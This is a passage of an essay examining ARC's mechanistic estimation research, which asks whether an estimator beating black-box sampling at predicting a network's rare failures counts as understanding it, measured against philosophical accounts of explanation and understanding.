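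Even a full solution might lose to sampling in practice, because the algorithm is likely to be complicated. ARC is also optimistic that a method that matches sampling in the worst case might do better in typical cases. It calls the setting "fairly narrow". A realistic network would be deeper, have more ordinary widths and be trained throughout.

### Inputs from the real world

In all of these examples, a formula describes the inputs. A chatbot's inputs come from people, and nobody can write down the distribution of those inputs. One participant in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that adding a generator that turns random bits into realistic inputs only moves the problem to the generator, which has also learned from real data and would have to be explained too.

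ARC proposes learning about the data from samples while still analysing the model mechanistically. In the simplest example from Winer at ARC, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown mean. The estimator uses real inputs to work out the mean, then calculates the model's average output over the resulting curve.

Suppose the standard deviation is 1, the true mean is 0, and the model fails whenever the input exceeds 4. The failure rate is about 1 in 32,000, so a run on 1,000 real inputs will almost always show no failures. If we instead use those inputs to estimate the mean and calculate the failure rate from the normal curve, the result will typically be within about 13% of the true rate. The squared error of both methods falls at the same rate as the number of inputs grows, but the second method's squared error is about 1,800 times smaller.

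That advantage depends entirely on knowing that the bell curve continues as far as 4, where there are no data. If one input in 10,000 came from a separate group centred on 4, the true failure rate would be more than twice as high, and a sample of 1,000 inputs would have a 90% chance of missing that group. Winer defends sampling the outside world on the grounds that nothing has optimised it to fool us. That answers the worry about deception, except where someone has poisoned the data, but a sample can still miss an unusual group of users by chance.

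For realistic data, ARC imagines representing facts about the environment with the same flexible tools that machine learning uses. One such fact might be that a calculator returns the right answer. ARC would like to learn roughly the facts that the model relies on, and expects to find them by learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss. Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on this problem, but now has definite technical questions to answer, whereas before it had no idea how to begin.

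### The distance to a frontier model

A trillion-parameter model is about 30 billion times as large as the largest trained network that ARC thinks it understands. ARC regards understanding AlgZoo's networks as practically a prerequisite for understanding language models, because language models can easily do the tasks those networks were trained on. It thinks that explaining networks with a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can explain one with billions.

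There doesn't seem to be a convenient halfway point either. When a reader of *Returning to ARC* suggested chess programs, ARC replied that these would avoid some of the trouble with unknown inputs, but that finding an explanation would be just as hard as for a language model. For chess programs, ARC's goal would be to predict win rates from any given position with less computation than playing the games.

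Christiano defines success for the whole programme by three conditions. ARC must be able to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently. Its methods must extend to real-world data while keeping knowledge of the environment separate from analysis of the model. The resulting estimates must be good enough to answer questions that sampling can't, but that should be easy for anyone who understood the model.

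In the discussion that followed, ARC said that it couldn't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". The analysis of the 32-parameter model took a great deal of manual work, and ARC wants an algorithm instead. It is prepared to abandon any method that scales worse than training does. Winer described continued failure on simple examples as a red flag. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is wrong, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months of August 2026.

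## Is cheap prediction the same thing as understanding?

Suppose ARC met all of Christiano's conditions for success. A developer could train a large model, run an explaining algorithm alongside it, and get reliable probabilities of catastrophe using a file that nobody can read. It isn't obvious that anyone would then understand the model. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about whether predicting something is the same as explaining it, and about what else understanding requires.

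### Consequences without calculation

The closest precedent for the sampling test is a criterion that the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed in 2005. They hold that people can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without exact calculation (quoted in Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022, *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*). For example, anyone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

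Physicists had already described understanding in this way. Galison (1998), in *Feynman's War*, quotes a 1947 letter in which Richard Feynman describes understanding as seeing "some of the qualitative consequences of the equations" without solving them in detail. According to Feynman, Paul Dirac claimed to understand an equation when he could figure out the characteristics of its solution without solving it (quoted on the blog *physics by seat of pants*, 2009).

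Dirac's remark describes cumulant propagation if we replace "equation" with "network" and "solving" with "running". Black-box sampling is equivalent to solving the equation 10,000 times and averaging the solutions.

The sampling test adds a limit on how much the estimator may calculate, set at the compute that sampling would need to reach the same accuracy. De Regt and Dieks hardly need such a limit for people, who can't calculate much in their heads. But *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) points out that the phrase "without performing exact calculations" is hard to apply to an algorithm, even though nothing else in the criterion is specific to humans. Krenn and Champion want a computable version of understanding that would apply to both people and machines. ARC's test is a candidate, at least for understanding networks.

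The sampling test doesn't measure qualitative understanding. For example, the small network outputs |x| − 1 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Someone who has noticed that its hidden neurons add up to |x| can see that x and −x give the same output, that every input between −1 and 1 gives 0, and that subtracting 2 instead of 1 would lower the average. But without some arithmetic, they can say little about the average except that it is small and positive. Cumulant propagation with third-order statistics estimates the average as accurately as 90,000 runs would, but doesn't reveal the symmetry or the flat stretch in the middle. The algorithm therefore does better on the sampling test, even though the person does better by De Regt and Dieks's criterion.

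In *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, a review of de Regt's 2017 book, Lawler raises two objections that are also relevant to the sampling test. The first is that recognising a theory's consequences seems to be a sign that the theory is intelligible, rather than what makes it so. Matching sampling may likewise be a sign of understanding rather than what constitutes it. The second is that de Regt's criterion commits him to the controversial view that citing a correlation can provide understanding. ARC is stricter on this point, because Winer's rule excludes correlations that nobody has derived, such as the fitted factor of 0.992 in one contest entry.

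### Prediction without explanation

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) treats an explanation as an argument. Its premises are general laws and particular conditions, all of them true, and its conclusion is the thing to be explained. One example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury first drops and then rises, because the glass warms and expands before the mercury does, and mercury expands more than glass. Anyone who had made this argument beforehand could have predicted the drop. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure and differ only in whether we already know the event has happened.

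A mechanistic estimate resembles an explanation of this kind, because it deduces the average output from the weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) goes further, describing mechanistic estimation as finding the reason for the average, where sampling only infers that one exists. But most of ARC's estimates would not meet Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions. Cumulant propagation treats the statistics it doesn't track as zero, which is usually false, and its conclusion doesn't strictly follow from its premises. The compact proofs by Gross and colleagues would come much closer to meeting the conditions. Hempel did later develop an account of explanations whose conclusions are only probable, and Salmon's *The Second Decade (1958-67)* dates the first attempt to 1962.

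Critics soon gave examples of predictions that don't explain anything. A falling barometer predicts a storm well but doesn't explain it, since a drop in air pressure causes both. The same can happen in a network. Suppose a neuron h = ReLU(x) feeds both a neuron b, which copies h, and the output, which equals 3h. The output is three times b on every input, so b predicts it perfectly. But setting b to zero would leave the output unchanged, because nothing in the network uses b.

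ARC requires an estimator to deduce its answer from the network's structure, which rules out using b as a barometer for the output. The estimator can't conclude that b and the output always move together because they did so on a hundred inputs. It has to find the connection in the weights, which lead back to h. It can then calculate the average output as 3 × 0.399, or about 1.2, without using b.

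The other standard counterexample is harder to block. When the Sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow. We can deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow and the angle of the Sun. The deduction is valid and uses true laws, but the shadow isn't the reason the pole is 10 metres high.

For a network version, let the output be |x|, the sum of the hidden neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). If the advice gives the average output as 0.798, an estimator can halve it, by symmetry, to get an average of 0.399 for each hidden neuron. This inference is correct and doesn't assume that unseen cases resemble observed ones, so ARC's conditions don't seem to rule it out. But it runs backward, from the output to the hidden neurons that produce it. Cumulant propagation avoids this only because it happens to work through the layers in order.

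Prediction without understanding is enough for someone who only wants the probability of a catastrophe. The difference matters when an engineer changes the network. If the engineer overwrites the output with a fixed value of 2, an estimator that relies on the backward rule will estimate each hidden average as 1, although the true value is still 0.399. The combined test described earlier would catch this error because it also requires the estimator to predict the effects of interventions.

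Critics also attacked the symmetry with explanations that don't predict. Salmon retells Michael Scriven's example of a car radiator that bursts because the owner left the car out on a freezing night without antifreeze. Scriven considers this explanation complete without the law that water expands when it freezes, which is needed only to justify the explanation if someone doubts it. Hempel and Oppenheim take the opposite view of a similar case, in which a car overturns because a tyre bursts at high speed. They say this explanation is incomplete because nobody could have predicted the accident from so little information.

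The same disagreement arises over a chess expert who can explain two programs' strengths and weaknesses but estimates their win rate less accurately than sampling does. Wu and colleagues suspect gaps in the expert's knowledge, which puts them on Hempel's side. A follower of Scriven would say that the expert already understands a good deal and that the sampling test does not detect this.

### The oracle that is always right

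Krenn and colleagues imagine an oracle that is never wrong about how a physics experiment will turn out, what a chemical reaction will produce or what a protein does. They think it would revolutionise science but leave scientists unsatisfied, because they also want to understand where the predictions come from. In *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that science already has oracles on a smaller scale. Their best-known example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structures of proteins with superhuman accuracy but doesn't directly contribute to the theory of how proteins fold.

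The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Explainable AI and the Nature of Understanding* reports the physicist David Deutsch's argument that accurate predictions are not all we need, because even with an oracle that could predict the result of any experiment, we would still have to know which experiments to ask about. Similarly, a developer with an oracle for a language model could learn the probability of any failure they could describe, but wouldn't learn of one they hadn't thought of.

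An oracle would beat sampling on every question. ARC's test excludes it only by requiring the estimator to be mechanistic, since an estimator that got each answer from an oracle would deduce nothing. But the oracle could still write the estimator's advice. If the weights were selected for an extreme average output, ARC allows the advice to state this, even when no training record supports it. The estimate is then deduced from an unverified claim, and the "reason" behind it is how the weights were selected, not how they work.

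Some black boxes are harmless, though. Kaiser and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Emily Sullivan. A scientist who needs a factorial doesn't care whether the program multiplies the numbers in a loop or calls itself repeatedly, because both methods give the right answer and the difference doesn't affect the science. According to Sullivan, the problem with oracles is uncertainty about whether the links between their inputs and predictions are valid.

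By this standard, an unreadable estimator could be as acceptable as a pocket calculator if someone proved that it worked. Wu and colleagues' theorems provide part of such a proof for wide random MLPs. Without a proof, people usually trust an unreadable system because of its track record, as they do AlphaFold. Relying on a track record amounts to sampling the system, which can't support a probability estimate of one in a trillion because nobody can observe enough cases to check it. So ARC has a practical reason to require deduction, whether or not deduction is enough for understanding.

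### Who has to understand

ARC accepts explanations as large and opaque as the network itself. The best argument for this is that an explanation people can understand has to leave out whatever they can't take in, and a rare failure may lie in what it omits. For example, leaving the "Tornado" mode out of a description of the Colorado neuron makes the description easier to read but less safe to rely on.

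People are also poor judges of their own understanding. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that AI tools can lead scientists to believe they understand more than they do. The philosopher Trout, in a dispute with de Regt, similarly distinguishes genuine from counterfeit understanding. An estimator's squared error doesn't depend on how well people feel they understand the network.

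In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt identifies understanding with a skill, the ability to use a theory to generate predictions, and a skill has to belong to someone. Lawler similarly argues that understanding is a relation between a phenomenon, an explanation and a subject, so the existence of an explanation isn't enough. This is a good objection to reading too much into the main form of the matching sampling principle, which requires only that good advice exist. If the principle is true, every network is understandable in ARC's sense, but it doesn't follow that anyone understands any of them.

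The "train and explain" form partly answers the objection, because an algorithm finds the advice and an estimator uses it. It is less clear whether the estimator can be the one that understands. De Regt doesn't seem to restrict understanding to people. Radboud University's *New publication on Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Understanding* announces a paper by de Regt and three colleagues about a benchmark for both humans and machines.

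Krenn and colleagues propose two conditions, either of which would be enough to show that a machine understands a theory:

1. The machine can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact computation, and use them in a new context.
2. The machine can transfer its understanding to a human expert.

For the second, they suggest a test in which a machine teaches a student, and a referee then questions the two separately. The machine passes if the referee can't tell which of them explains better.

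ARC's estimator could satisfy something like the first condition, since it has to answer questions drawn after the advice was written, although its answers are numbers, not qualitative consequences. It can't satisfy the second. In 2022, Krenn and colleagues believed that a machine with real understanding should always be able to teach it, even if it was far beyond human knowledge. Krenn and Champion are less confident of this. An AI system designed more than a dozen gravitational-wave detectors that should be more sensitive than existing plans. After half a year of analysis, the researchers could calculate what the designs would do but still couldn't see why they worked.

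That case isn't a counterexample to the sampling test, though it may look like prediction without understanding. Calculating how a design performs is the equivalent of running a network, and the researchers had no shortcut. When Krenn's group does understand a design, it can predict performance with less computation. For example, its program Theseus represents quantum-optics experiments as simplified graphs. From a solution for entangling qubits, which have two levels, the researchers immediately saw the underlying structure and extended it to systems with more levels.

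ARC's defenders could also say that people only need to understand the estimator. Nobody follows all 2.8 million third-order cumulants of a layer, but researchers know what a cumulant is and why the method works on random networks. This is a real form of understanding, and it carries over from one network to the next. It depends on the estimator being simple enough to understand, which the contest didn't require. 504aldo's estimator relies on a pattern that its designer can't explain.

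In *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, Stuart draws distinctions that remove some of the disagreement. Explanatory understanding is roughly a grasp of a correct explanation, objectual understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a subject fit together, and pragmatic understanding is being able to do something. Matching black-box sampling is evidence of pragmatic understanding, while the loan applicant and the chess expert's admirers want explanatory understanding. Philosophers don't agree on how these kinds relate. In *Towards Ideal Understanding*, Hubert and Malfatti (2023) include intelligibility among five conditions for ideal understanding but argue that novel predictions are not a condition, which is almost the reverse of ARC's priorities.

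Understanding can also come in degrees. Lawler complains that de Regt says this without providing a way to measure the degree. The sampling test measures it by the number of runs sampling would need to reach the same accuracy, but this measure is unreliable on a single question. For example, adding correct fourth-order statistics made the estimate for the |x| − 1 network worse.

A more reasonable measure of understanding is the range of questions someone can answer. On this view, the chess expert understands the programs' styles of play but not their win rate, and cumulant propagation captures a random network's averages but not its response to a particular input. Asking whether someone understands a network then makes sense only if we specify which questions we mean.

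### Which questions count

In a paper that Salmon discusses, Sylvain Bromberger compares the question of how high Mount Kilimanjaro is with the question of why kettles hum just before the water boils. He didn't know either answer. He could have listed every candidate for the height, since it had to be some number between 100 and 30,000 feet, but he couldn't think of any answer to the kettle question that might be right. Telling him the mountain's height would have answered the first question without explaining why the mountain is that high.

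"What is the expected output?" is like the question about Kilimanjaro because its answer is a number. The same is true of every other question in ARC's principle, even with contexts. Someone can therefore know the average accurately without knowing why the behaviour occurs, what would change it, or what happens on a different distribution of inputs.

The |x| − 1 network has an average output of 0.167 when the inputs have a standard deviation of 1. Doubling the standard deviation raises the average to 0.79, nearly five times as much, which nobody could predict from the first figure alone. Rerunning cumulant propagation with only means and covariances gives 0.84. The method can therefore account for a change of distribution, but only once someone specifies the new one. Advice written for one distribution might also be useless for another.

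The test can include questions about changes in a similar way, by letting the context specify an intervention. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counts the ability to manipulate a model, and to predict how its target would behave in counterfactual scenarios, among the central features of scientific understanding. If an estimator could answer a wide range of such questions, its accuracy would be hard to dismiss as luck.

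The "why" questions are more awkward. We could try to replace "Why did the bank's network turn down this applicant?" with a numerical question, such as whether the applicant would have got the loan with a higher income, but running the network once with each income answers that exactly. When the context fixes the whole input, there is no randomness to average over, and a single run is a perfectly good mechanistic estimate. A clerk who has never looked inside the network could answer as well as someone who has. De Regt and Dieks's criterion is more demanding here, because it requires understanding to let us avoid exact calculations such as running the network.

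The sampling test can therefore show whether we understand a network only when the questions cover many cases at once. For the bank, these might include how often a pay rise changes the decision for applicants in one postcode, or how deleting a group of neurons would change the approval rate. The bank would learn a lot from the answers about what its network relies on, but the applicant still wouldn't get a reason in words.

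Widening the questions in this way brings the test closer to rival criteria for understanding. The causal criterion requires predicting the effects of interventions. Asking for the average activation of every neuron, as the 2026 contest did, checks some of the network's internal workings as well as its output. Because the advice has a fixed maximum length, adding questions that the estimator can't foresee favours advice that compresses the network's structure, and some philosophers define understanding as this kind of compression.

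The widened test would still differ from all of them. Because it limits computation, a simple causal model that is right 99% of the time would fail whenever sampling with the same amount of computation is more accurate. An answer could also pass if it came from a text that no human can follow, which supporters of the causal and faithfulness criteria usually want to avoid. To make the test require human understanding, we could replace the estimator with a person and the FLOPs with working hours, and ask whether an hour with the explanation leads to better predictions than an hour spent running the network. This would be a simulatability test with a baseline. It would probably be useful, but few of the explanations ARC has in mind could pass it.

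A wider test is also harder to agree on. When the test is one average over one distribution, people who agree on the distribution have little left to argue about. When it mixes averages, interventions and changed inputs, someone has to decide how much each counts, and two laboratories could reach opposite verdicts on the same estimator by choosing different weights. De Regt could accept that, because intelligibility on his account already varies with the context and the scientific community. It is more of a problem for ARC, which adopted the sampling test to have a definite standard for when its methods were good enough.
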